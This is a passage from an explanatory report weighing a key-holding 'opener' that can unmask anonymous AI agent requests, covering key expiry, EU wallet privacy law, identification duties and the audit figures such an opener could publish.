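Opening keys can also expire. If an agent signs 1,000 requests a day for ten years under one opening key, a thief who steals that key can unmask all 3.65 million requests. If the opener changes its key every three months and destroys each old one when the time for complaints has passed, each key can unmask only about 91,000. This restores some of the protection that Abelson and colleagues said escrow takes away. However, nobody can prove that the opener kept no copy, and victims who discover a fraud after the key is destroyed would have no way to trace it.

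### What the law requires

The EU's regulation on digital identity wallets, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, contains the most relevant rule against tracking. The wallets' technical design must not give credential issuers or anyone else data that would let them track or link what a user does with a credential, unless the user has explicitly agreed. The design must also support unlinkable presentations where a service doesn't need to identify the user. Services may not refuse pseudonyms unless the law requires identification.

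An opener, who can decrypt a user's name, fits awkwardly with this rule because somebody could use the encrypted name attached to every presentation to track the user, even if courts limit access to the key. Supporters could reply that nobody can link presentations without a lawful opening, or that the user agreed to be traceable. That consent would mean little if every service demanded it. An optional opener for orders shipped before payment would be easier to defend than a compulsory one for every errand. The rule covers wallets, so it may not protect an agent that uses some other credential.

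Duties to identify people mostly apply to particular activities, such as opening a bank account. Even in China, linking an agent to a person under the national scheme is voluntary.

Lawmakers' 2026 proposals for agent-run companies in Argentina and Delaware would give a victim someone to sue, but they would not require every agent to be traceable.

### Figures that would settle the dispute

Both sides make claims that an opener could test by publishing the right figures. ICANN shows that regular reporting is practical. Since new disclosure duties for registrars took effect in August 2025, ICANN has kept a monthly series on complaints about them. An opener for agents should publish at least the following:

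- the number of requests, openings and refusals, by type of requester and alleged harm
- how long each decision took, and how many people contested it
- how many openings led to the person responsible, and how many victims recovered anything
- how many openings a court or auditor later found unjustified, and any thefts of keys or case files

A refusal rate is hard to interpret without the reasons for the refusals. An opener that denies 55% of requests may be protecting people well, ignoring victims, or receiving mostly requests that lack evidence. Independent auditors would need to examine a random sample of cases. If they checked 300 openings and found none unjustified, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all recorded openings were unjustified. They would miss any openings that the opener kept out of its records, so the audit would have to be combined with a scheme like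 Daza and colleagues'.

Even a rate of unjustified openings below 1% might be too high if those openings targeted journalists or political opponents. Changes in the reasons for openings matter too. If fraud's share of openings fell from 90% in the first year to 40% in the third, and minor offences made up the difference, the critics' prediction of function creep would have come true.

Services that use anonymous credentials without an opener should publish their losses as well. If shops that take deposits lose £2 in every £1,000 to fraud and shops that rely on an opener lose the same, the opener adds a risk to privacy without reducing fraud. If the shops without an opener lose £20 in every £1,000, or victims of large attacks recover money only where an opener exists, the case for having one is much stronger.
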